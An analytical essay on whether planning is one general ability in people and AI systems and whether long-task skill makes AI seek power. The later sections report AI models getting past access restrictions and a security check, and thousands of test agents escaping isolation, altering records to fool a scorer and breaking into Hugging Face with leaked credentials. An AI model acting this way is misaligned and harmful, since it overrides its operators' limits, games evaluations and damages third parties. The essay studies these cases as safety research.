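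Thirty people played over five sessions. By the end they looked about one move further ahead and missed fewer patterns, but they were no better at judging positions. Their ratings rose by 90 points, enough for an expected score of about 63 per cent against a player at their starting level. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. A thousand users of a mobile app showed a similar increase in depth over their first hundred games. They also got better at judging positions, perhaps because they started out worse at it.

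Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that practice makes the relevant patterns easier to see, so players can evaluate more positions in the same time and search deeper. If so, part of the apparent improvement in planning is better knowledge of the game, which would not help much in a different one. In another of their experiments, 30 people planned deeper when they had up to 20 seconds for each move instead of 5, but they played no better, apparently because they overlooked more patterns.

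The researchers never tested whether their players had become better at anything else. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* concludes that people think about unfamiliar games with quick, shallow simulations, whereas its model of practised four-in-a-row players searches about five moves deep. This suggests that people don't carry deep planning over to a new game, though following the same people from one game to the next would be a better test.

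*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) addresses an old dispute about how much of a chess expert's advantage comes from looking ahead. Recognising familiar patterns may matter more, at least early on. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes a study of university students in which the ability to rebuild real chess positions from memory explained 35 per cent of the differences in novices' skill, while the time they spent planning did not predict their skill.

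### Brain injury and intelligence

In 1991 the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three people with frontal lobe injuries. According to *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning*, they did well on a wide range of standard tests of mental control but had marked difficulty with two tasks that required them to organise their own behaviour and set priorities. One involved running errands in a shopping area. The other gave them six tasks, too little time to finish them all, and rules about the order in which to attempt them, but no cue for when to switch.

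*Personally salient, emotionally negative task contexts provoke goal neglect in depression* reports that patients with frontal damage could say that they meant to switch between the six tasks but often didn't switch. An abstract from the *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* describes a similar problem in patients with left frontal lobe damage, who approached the test sensibly but broke its rules.

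These cases show that people can lose execution coherence while keeping other abilities that planning needs. They are less informative about premise 3, because the split is between making a plan and following it, not between one domain and another. A patient who could still plan a holiday but not a meal, despite remembering how to cook, would be better evidence for the separate-skills hypothesis.

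*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) used the four-in-a-row game to examine a smaller region, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Ten patients with damage there had a median rating about 100 points below that of eight patients with damage elsewhere. They missed more patterns and looked less far ahead, although the difference in depth was not significant in the comparison with healthy people. In a larger group that included nearly all these patients, those with damage to the region and those with damage elsewhere had similar scores on Raven's matrices and tests of working memory.

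Holton and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which damage to the same brain region impaired performance on both real-world errands and the Tower of London puzzle. Errands, a puzzle and a board game have little subject matter in common, so this is evidence that people use shared machinery to plan, but it is weak because the studies tested different patients and the region may support something broader than planning, such as attention to what matters.

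Fluid intelligence is an obvious candidate for that machinery. The neuroscientist John Duncan has proposed that a "multiple-demand network" of frontal and parietal regions helps people break complex tasks into parts, since the same regions become active during many kinds of difficult task. But fluid intelligence doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In 2010, María Roca, Duncan and others found that it accounted for some problems caused by frontal damage but not others, including poor performance on the Hotel Task, which asks people to divide 15 minutes between five jobs involved in running a hotel.

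### Executives who change companies

Executives plan over years, and some move between companies and industries. This makes Barak and Edelman's doubt that leadership transfers between settings partly testable.

Boris Groysberg and colleagues at Harvard Business School followed 20 executives who left General Electric to lead other companies. GE was famous for training managers, but the executives' results, measured by share price, varied widely. Companies did better when their needs matched the executive's experience, such as when a company that had to cut costs hired someone who had cut them before. The general-procedure hypothesis would predict this, but the sample is tiny and share prices depend on much more than one person's planning.

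Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar studied a larger sample of about 500 managers who had worked for at least two companies. They found that managers tended to take habits with them, such as how readily they borrowed money or bought other businesses, and that some managers were associated with better company performance wherever they went. This is some evidence for a general ability, but the pattern could also come from hiring, since a board that already wants to expand may pick someone known for expanding. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce later studied changes of chief executive that boards had not chosen to make, such as those following a death, and found little sign that new leaders imposed a personal style.

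Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. An executive who succeeds twice may be good at planning, at choosing people or at persuading investors. One who fails in a new industry may plan as well as ever but not know which suppliers to trust.

### Which hypothesis fits best

The evidence fits the general-procedure hypothesis best, though not by a wide margin. The training experiments are hard to reconcile with a trainable general ability. Completely separate skills would not explain why chess players do well at an unfamiliar puzzle, or why damage to one small brain region impairs such different tasks.

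People also seem to use similar shortcuts in different tasks. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people drop unpromising options early, limit how far they look ahead and divide problems into smaller ones. In one theory it describes, a person simulates a few steps and uses past experience to judge what comes after. Someone who planned this way could use the same method in any domain but would choose well only where their experience was a good guide.

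The review leaves open whether findings from chess and four-in-a-row apply to other kinds of planning. Someone who thinks planning is a set of separate skills could also argue that the shared shortcuts are just skills that are useful in many kinds of planning. If enough of the skills are useful in every kind, this hypothesis makes nearly the same predictions as the hypothesis that planning is one ability.

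If planning is a general procedure, people transfer it poorly to new domains mainly because each domain takes years to learn. Language models pick up much of that knowledge in training, so the same hypothesis could predict that their planning skill transfers well.

Training also differs between people and neural networks. A course for adults changes a small part of what they know and may not affect their fluid intelligence, whereas developers can change every connection in a neural network and train it on thousands of kinds of task at once. So the failure of brain training in people is a poor guide to what large-scale training can do.

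But machines can also be much narrower than any person. A chess program can only play chess, yet it plans its moves better than any grandmaster. Psychologists can't study a person that narrow, because every grandmaster has also learned to cross a road, plan a journey and guess what other people want.

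## Whether planning is one ability in AI systems

A chess program plans in only one domain, but AI researchers have built planners that work in many. The oldest kind, the classical planner, takes a problem written in a formal language such as PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language). One file lists the possible actions and what each requires and changes. Another lists the objects, the starting position and the goal. For a delivery firm, the files might specify that a truck can drive between two towns only if a road connects them, and that a parcel in Leeds has to reach Dover. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

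The same program can schedule lifts, plan how to make sandwiches or direct robots on Mars without any change to its code. But its only information about lifts or sandwiches comes from the files, so somebody has to write down every relevant rule first, and nobody knows how to do that for an election campaign.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns how a game works by playing it. It trains a neural network to predict the results of moves and uses those predictions to search ahead. With the same algorithm, DeepMind matched its best programs at Go, chess and shogi and set a record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games. However, DeepMind had to train a new network for each game, and the network trained on Go could not play chess.

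Both systems fit the general-procedure hypothesis, that planning is a method that works only as well as the knowledge available in each domain. They can't show whether planning skill carries over from one domain to another, because neither keeps what it learned in one when it moves to the next. Language models are a better test because a single network handles every subject and has already learned something about most of them.

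### Planning problems with the names removed

In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of formal planning problems for language models. Many came from Blocksworld, in which the planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems, but almost none after the researchers replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words. Renaming the actions doesn't change the logic of the problems, so GPT-4 was probably relying on what it had read about stacking blocks rather than working from the rules.

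Later models do far better on much harder problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new problems in eight domains. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps, whereas some of the new ones had hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the rules, the problem and two worked examples from other domains. It had one attempt, without tools, and a separate program checked its plan. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string and ran the test again. The table gives the number of problems solved, with two classical planners for comparison:

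| Planner or model | Meaningful names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (classical, a 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems without the names. Its written reasoning shows that it still regularly recognised familiar puzzles from their structure in four of the eight domains. But it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognised, so recognition doesn't seem to explain much of its success.

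It solved all 45 problems in Spanner, a domain about collecting tools to tighten nuts, but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, which is about coordinating planetary robots. LAMA showed the opposite pattern, solving 15 in Spanner and 34 in Rovers, even though it uses the same search procedure for everything. A system can therefore have one planning method and still do much better in some domains than in others, so uneven results alone don't show that it has separate planning skills.

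A much smaller model gave the opposite result and apparently learned a separate skill for each domain it was trained on. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on problems and solutions from ten PDDL domains. It produced valid plans for 82.9 per cent of new problems in those domains, but for none of the 500 problems in two domains it had not seen. Rewarding it for any plan that passed a checker, instead of training it to copy correct plans, did not change its performance in the unseen domains. Even in familiar domains, its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed the names or the format of the plans.

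Results from the same kind of test suggest that planning is a set of separate skills in a small model and a general procedure in the largest ones. The models differed in both size and training, so these two studies can't show which mattered more. Either way, a failure to transfer in a small model is weak evidence about a frontier model.

The large models' success on PDDL problems is also limited evidence that they can plan in other settings. A PDDL problem comes with a complete and correct description of its world. Nothing unexpected happens, nobody interferes, and the model never has to notice that its plan has failed. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues gave open research questions struggled to notice when their plans had failed.

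### Planning inside the network

Because a correct plan doesn't reveal how a model found it, interpretability researchers look for the answer in the activity inside its network. In 2025 Anthropic did this while Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Before it wrote any of that line, its network contained patterns of activity that the researchers had linked to "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". The model had chosen where the line would end and then found words that led there, which is planning on a very small scale.

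Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that when the network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, chooses a move, it also represents likely later moves. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) looks for internal world models in language models trained on Blocksworld. The models' success rate dropped on problems with six blocks, more than they had trained on, and was close to zero with ten. The researchers did not test whether the models used their internal representations to make choices.

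These findings are very little evidence about plans that last for days. A line of verse is about ten words long, while an agent that works for days may write millions of words and can keep its plan in notes and task lists that it rereads. A network that looks a few words ahead may not be able to hold a week-long plan, and an agent whose network holds no such plan may still have one in its notes.

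The rhyming and chess studies each looked at one task. A study that compared domains would be more useful for premise 3. If the same internal mechanisms were active when a model planned a software project and when it planned a negotiation, and disabling them made the model worse at planning both, that would be good evidence for a shared ability.

### Time horizons in different domains

METR's main time-horizon series covers software and closely related work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons in other domains from published benchmark scores. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competitive programming, maths contests and science questions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. Horizons in all these domains were growing at similar rates,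 most doubling every two to six months. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

A horizon 50 times shorter than another is log₂(50), or about 5.6, doublings behind it. At four months per doubling, computer use was nearly two years behind software and improving at roughly the same rate.

That gap may have little to do with planning. In one computer-use benchmark, 75 per cent of failures were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks, and an agent with a good plan will still fail if it can't click the right button. The figures are also old and rough. METR often had only a model's overall score, so it had to assume how quickly success fell as tasks got longer. And the benchmarks barely test the skills of managers, who do much of the long-range planning in the economy.

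The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has produced a newer series for hacking tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), which uses an 80 per cent success rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks since late 2024, at the same success rate.

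A shared ability would produce these similar trends, but so would separate training in both fields. Hacking and software engineering also have a lot in common, since finding a flaw in a program usually requires understanding how it works. The trends therefore show at most that skill carries over to a closely related field.

AISI's "cyber ranges" test longer plans. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The agents started with access to the network and nobody defended it, so they had to organise a long attack without having to outwit a defender. AISI is now adding active defences to its tests.

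### One factor behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Researchers often summarise such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation in a large collection of benchmarks. In Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it accounts for 90 per cent across 19 models and five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses a related method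 on 156 models and ten benchmarks and finds one factor that accounts for 75 per cent. In tests of human intelligence, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent.

Correlations like these can arise without one general ability, so they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Among children aged 4 to 12, those with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older. Newer AI models likewise tend to use more computing power and broader training data, which can raise all their scores together.

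A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each score is the sum of a trend that all benchmarks share and a part that belongs to that benchmark alone. If the trend has variance *T* and the separate part has variance *U*, the correlation between two benchmarks is

*r* = *T*/(*T* + *U*)

When *T* is four times *U*, the correlation is 0.8. When the correlation is 0.73, *T* is less than three times *U*. But if the trend depends only on release date, a high score on one benchmark doesn't help predict the score on another among models released on the same day.

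Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures. The models with METR time horizons range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Model size is only part of the explanation, though. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which size explained only 25 per cent of the variation in the general factor.

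Comparing models of about the same age removes some of the trend. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when models specially trained in reasoning began to appear. The later group had just four models, so this is only weak evidence that abilities were starting to separate.

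Epoch AI's second component is more directly relevant to planning. Models score high on it if they are unusually good at simulated office work, operating a computer and building factories in the video game Factorio, and weaker at vision and very hard maths. Skill at tasks with many linked steps may therefore be partly separate from skill at exam questions, yet shared between office work and Factorio. However, the component is only borderline significant. The five highest-scoring models were also all versions of Claude, so Anthropic could have produced this pattern by training its models for each kind of agent work.

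### Training on one task and testing on another

Experiments that train a model in one domain and test it in another avoid much of this ambiguity. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, in one of four simulated environments at a time. ALFWorld consists of household chores, WebShop of online shopping and SciWorld of laboratory experiments, while Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing a box without getting it stuck. The table gives success rates in per cent:

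| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

The model improved greatly in whichever environment it trained in and got worse in the others, in all twelve comparisons. Training in Sokoban or SciWorld, the environments that took the most steps, generally lowered its other scores the least. The model did better in the laboratory after training in Sokoban than after training on household chores, although the chores resemble laboratory work much more closely. Practice at harder planning may therefore preserve something general.

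Other experiments have found gains. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), models trained by playing noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against copies of themselves. One model with 4 billion parameters raised its average score on eight academic benchmarks, mostly in maths and science, from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4 per cent.

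A simple card game can't have taught the model much mathematics. More likely, playing it got the model to reason carefully with knowledge it already had. The model was a base model, with little training beyond predicting text. A Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions gained only 2 percentage points. None of the eight benchmarks tests planning.

Gains from training on games also seem to depend on what the game has in common with the test. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports that playing Snake helped a model with maths problems about coordinates, while a game about rotating objects helped with angles and lengths. This resembles Thorndike and Woodworth's theory that people transfer learning between domains with shared features. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that ordinary self-play tends to teach tricks that work only in the game being played. It reports that rewarding reasoning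 that isn't specific to the game led to better transfer to maths and programming.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) comes closest to testing whether planning transfers. It reports that training on Sokoban or Tetris improved performance on both Blocksworld and WebShop. This conflicts with the results of Liu, Guan and colleagues, whose model got worse at WebShop after training on Sokoban. Any of several differences could explain the conflict, including the starting model, the amount of training or how the researchers presented the game. Planning skill can apparently transfer in small models, but not reliably.

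Frontier developers train much larger models on many kinds of task at once, which more strongly favors methods that work across all of them. None of these researchers trained such a model on long software projects alone to see whether it also got better at negotiating.

### Strategy against opponents

Tests of strategy against opponents are especially relevant to premise 3, because people would resist a takeover. The board game Diplomacy has some of the relevant features. Seven players negotiate in private, make promises that nobody enforces, and reveal their moves at the same time. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league and finished in the top 10 per cent of people who had played more than one game. But Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning algorithm, and Meta built and trained the system for Diplomacy. Cicero showed that a machine could combine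 negotiation and planning in one game, but not that the skill would carry over to another.

In 2025 Alexander Duffy and colleagues built a harness that lets language models play Diplomacy without special training. The larger models played best, but even small ones could play adequately. This suggests that some strategic skill comes with general training, though the models had probably read a lot about the game, and larger models are better at most things.

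A game of Diplomacy has fixed rules and ends after a limited number of turns. A player whose plot fails can play again. The price agreement that Claude Opus 4.6 made with rival agents in Andon Labs' vending simulation was a short-term move. None of this research tests whether a model that is good at long projects can also run a secret campaign for months against people who are looking for it.

### Whether premise 3 holds

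Premise 3 is too strong if it means that getting better at planning in one domain automatically makes a system better at planning in all the others. Narrow training often fails to transfer and can even make a system worse in other domains. The premise is probably true in the weaker sense that frontier models have a general planning procedure, which they can apply to unfamiliar problems when they know how the domain works. Corrêa and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. Language models also know a great deal about politics, finance and war, so a model trained to plan commercial projects would probably not be a beginner in those domains. How much worse it would plan there than in its usual work is unknown.

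The argument may hold even if planning is not a single ability. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability underlies all the skills, so developers who improve it improve every skill. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work to supply each one. Benchmark scores would look about the same in either world.

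If developers train one model in every kind of planning that a takeover would need, it matters little whether those skills share a mechanism, because the model can learn each one separately. The conclusion would then depend on how much commercial training covers rather than on premise 3.

Commercial demand could cover many of the skills a takeover would require. Companies want AI that can manage budgets, coordinate other agents, negotiate and find security flaws. Political parties and armed forces have their own reasons to pay for strategy. But few legitimate customers need an agent that can hide its purpose for months from people trying to discover it, or carry out a plan it can never rehearse. If planning skills are separate, AI systems could remain weak at these parts of a takeover long after they become good at business. The weakness would be smaller if planning is a general procedure,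 because the systems would mainly lack practice and knowledge specific to those tasks.

Developers would also have more choice in the contingent world. Epoch AI points out that each improvement there has to be funded, so broad progress lasts only as long as the investment does. A developer could in principle decline to fund a particular skill, but that would protect people only if the model didn't learn it from training meant for something else.

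## Whether skill at long tasks leads an AI to seek power

The three premises concern what AI systems can do, and a system that could take power might never try to. Carlsmith lists the ability to plan and caring about distant outcomes as separate conditions. Some researchers think the two tend to occur together, because whatever makes a system good at long tasks also makes it pursue its aims stubbornly. If they are right, developers who train AI for long tasks may give it a motive to take over as well as some of the ability it would need.

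### Soares's argument

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, made this case in 2023. He began with the common observations that the AI of the time was bad at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects or a series of books with lots of foreshadowing, and that it didn't seem to want anything. He claimed these were more or less the same fact.

He meant "want" in a behavioural sense that involves no feelings. A system wants something if it keeps returning to that target whatever gets in its way. Suppose a site manager has to finish a school by September. When the steel arrives late, she brings the plumbing forward, and when the plumber falls ill, she finds another. Anyone watching could work out her target without knowing how she felt about it.

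Soares's argument has four steps:

1. Long projects run into surprises that nobody can list beforehand.
2. A complete plan would have to say what to do after every possible surprise, which makes it far too big to write. Twenty experiments with three possible results each can turn out in nearly 3.5 billion ways.
3. A system can therefore finish long projects only if it works out what to do as events unfold and deals with obstacles as it meets them.
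4. A system that does this reliably, for many kinds of obstacle, wants things in the behavioural sense.

He treats wanting as a matter of degree. A chess program has a little of it, since it steers the game towards checkmate however its opponent plays.

Soares adds that the system need not want what its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people want good food, warmth and company, which happened to serve that end. An AI system could likewise do well in training because its wants led to good results there, and then pursue something else once it had more options. People who tried to correct it would then be another obstacle to getting what it wanted.

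The danger depends mostly on this second claim. A system that persistently pursued only the goal of finishing the school by September might cause problems on the building site but would have little reason to take over a country.

### Where the target comes from

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares had overstated the link. A system can "want X" in the sense that, when asked, it proposes good strategies for getting X and adapts them to obstacles. People can change what such a system wants by asking for something else. Arguments for AI risk depend on a second kind of wanting, in which people can't control or test what the system wants. Christiano said that moving from the first kind to the second "seems like a sleight of hand".

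His test is to give the same system a different goal. A model might help a tenant fight an eviction, then help a landlord carry one out. If it works equally hard for both, it has the skill to pursue either goal without having a stake in the outcome.

One answer to Christiano is that a system may pursue a target persistently even if the model inside it has no goals. A harness can repeatedly prompt the model for the next step and act on each reply, and anyone in the way would have to deal with the whole system, not just the model. But the target would still come from whoever set up the harness, and a new instruction should still change it.

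Others in the discussion pointed out that the parts of a system can have much shorter-term goals than the whole. A company can pursue a plan for decades with employees who mostly want to please their managers this month. The parts still have plenty of goals, but how far ahead those goals reach matters a great deal for a takeover.

Another objection is that a chess program plans well but does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board, because its goal exists only within the game. Skill at planning evidently doesn't give a system goals about everything. This is less reassuring about language-model agents, which have the information that they run on computers, that people can stop them and that something will score their work.

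Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, disagreed and made a prediction. He expected AI systems to manage long tasks without goals that persist from one situation to another, and thought that most of their agency would come from harnesses that prompted for it. He gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. He was 85 per cent confident that, if so, a system as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. But he admitted that he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept, so there is no agreed way to score this second part of the prediction, which matters most here.

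Much of this dispute is about words. Christiano and Soares could agree that good long-horizon agents work around obstacles. They disagree about whether an agent's goal will keep changing when people change its instructions, which depends on what the agent learns in training.

### What training on short tasks teaches

Barak and Edelman think training gives little reason to expect long-term goals. In reinforcement learning, a system rewarded only at the end of a task learns little from attempts that never reach the end. Because errors accumulate, the share of attempts that reach it shrinks quickly as tasks get longer. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short objectives, even if the systems then work for long periods.

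Barak and Edelman argue that a system trained on a short objective has no general reason to sacrifice present reward for future reward. Their example is an AI programmer rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests. Suppose that, once in use, it also writes the tests for its own future code. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score now and get easy scores from then on. They think this worry is unfounded because training rewarded each task separately, so the system never learned to maximise the total.

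They make the same point about GPT-3, which learned by predicting the next word in text written by people. When it generates text, it could make later words easy to predict by repeating "blah". The first few repetitions would score badly, but after ten or so, each new "blah" would be almost certain. GPT-3 doesn't do this because its training never rewarded making a bad prediction now to get better ones later.

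They conclude only that a long-term goal won't necessarily emerge from short-term training unless it is connected to the training objective. They accept that one could emerge by accident, but expect preventing this to be easier than giving good values to a system built to care about the long term.

The GPT-3 example is also dated. Developers now use reinforcement learning on whole tasks, so a model can learn to accept a setback early in a run if that raises its final score. Barak and Edelman's argument still gives some reason to doubt that a model will have goals for what happens after the run ends, but it doesn't apply to plans that can be completed within the run.

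Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, made a similar argument in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026. He agrees that developers could easily train a deceptive model by accident. But he doesn't expect them to use reinforcement learning on year-long runs, only "over a week or a month at most". By default, Shah expects a model trained this way to take whatever chances it has to get a high score by the end of the run. He thinks taking over the world would be worthwhile only for a goal with a considerably longer horizon.

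Shah doesn't rule out such goals. Deceptive habits that a model learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and he thinks this is plausible enough to justify a lot of work to prevent it. He also takes little comfort from how well current models follow instructions, because he worries about models whose work people can no longer understand, and he says current models are not yet like that.

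A week is also long enough to gather resources on a small scale. By the earlier rule for when gathering resources is worthwhile, an agent that cares about its output over seven days benefits from doubling its resources if that takes less than three and a half days. If the attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success, and failure ends the run, the doubling has to take less than about 28 hours. So even if Shah is right that short runs make a takeover unattractive, a model could still have good reason to take a password or some extra computing power.

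### How short training could still produce long goals

Christiano, in a reply to Barak and Edelman, described two ways this could happen. In the first, developers lengthen the horizon themselves. For example, a business might train an AI to write code for its website and score the code by the next day's sales. The AI may learn tricks that raise sales for a day but do damage later. When the business notices, it starts scoring the code by sales over a week. This stops the one-day tricks but rewards any trick that lasts a week, so the business moves to a month. Each correction gives the AI a reason to take a longer view, and Christiano imagined this happening throughout the economy.

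This mechanism depends on developers responding to tampering by waiting longer for results. They could have people judge the AI's decisions directly instead, although Christiano thought this might make the AI less capable, by an unknown amount. A developer who waits a year for each score also gets very few scores, which is part of why Shah doesn't expect year-long runs.

The second mechanism works even if every run is short. If training happens to give a model some long-term goal, and the model understands that it is in training, it has a reason to score well so that training won't change the goal. Many long-term goals would lead to the same high scores, but very few short-term goals would. Developers could not easily detect such a long-term goal by watching the model, since it would behave well with or without one.

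Christiano called it a messy empirical question what kind of goals would result from training. He put the overall risk of trouble at 10 to 20 per cent, compared with 80 to 90 per cent on a more pessimistic view. His position seems to reflect the arguments fairly, since they give reasons why long-term goals could appear, but none shows that such goals would be the usual result.

### OpenAI's long-running model

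By the summer of 2026, there was evidence on this question as well as argument. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company designed to work by itself for very long periods, and which had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of the model, then paused access because it kept acting outside its limits. When it met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user.

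In one case, the model was taking part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them on a public website. The model spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, then published the results on the website. Earlier models had given up on that part of the job.

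In another case, the model saw that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem. These solutions were private, but the model tried to get them. When a security check stopped it, the model found a way around the check. It told the user what it was doing.

Both cases fit Soares's description of a system that returns to its target despite obstacles, and they support his view that this comes with skill at long tasks. Neither looks like a long-range plan. The model was trying to publish a result that the contest called for and to solve a problem that someone had given it. Its openness also counts against a hidden goal, since a system waiting for a chance to take power would have had good reason to avoid attention.

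The contest also raises a problem for Christiano's reply. He said people could control what such a system wants through the prompt, but the model kept to the task and ignored the restriction, though its instructions included both. A user may be able to choose the target but not what the model treats as an obstacle to it.

The model may have broken some limits because it lost track of them. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and when it trained the model to remember them better, the model behaved well for longer. Any violations caused by forgetting reveal little about the model's goals.

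OpenAI later replayed some of the earlier situations with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. In one of these, the model noticed that something it had been using was gone. It then looked through other machines in its owner's part of the system and tried, but failed, to reach some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI saw no good reason for this. The case is slight evidence that the model sought access it didn't need, though it may just have been looking for what it had lost.

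OpenAI chose which examples to publish, so they can't show how often such things happen.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved far more agents and much more planning. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

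Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent" and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

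Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. According to ExploitGym's own authors, the specified weakness is no use against roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the targets. Within hours of meeting, the agents worked out how to produce the proof without attacking anything. They had read about the test, however, and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject proof that they got this way. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so they could have submitted it for full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they imagined:

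- On 8 July, an agent decided that its task was impossible and left a message asking for ideas. More than 50 agents were soon exchanging messages.
- On 9 July, that agent passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent organised others to pursue three approaches: swapping in easier targets, altering the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the scoring.
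- On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet.
- On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's systems and hundreds of others joined them.
- Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside shut them down.
- On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out those that remained.

This behaviour was driven by planning, with the agents setting subgoals, dividing up the work, trying out ideas and changing course when something failed. The organiser gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

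But nobody appears to have planned the attack on Hugging Face in advance. It grew out of one line of work when an agent found a way in by chance, much as Cortés improvised most of his campaign. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's early account that the agents were trying to steal solutions. METR's later investigation found that they mostly hoped to learn how the scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

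Along the way they gained power in Carlsmith's sense, including private data, other people's computers and administrator control of one of OpenAI's internal systems. They seem to have wanted it for the test. The organiser supported the attack partly because it hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice targets. When the agents it had assigned found no connection, it appeared to lose interest. An agent that valued access in itself would have had a reason to hold on to it. (This organiser's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.)

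The incident mostly matches Shah's prediction. Agents on runs of a few days did whatever they thought would earn a pass, including some things that were serious crimes by human standards, and they didn't need a goal that extended beyond the week to do so.

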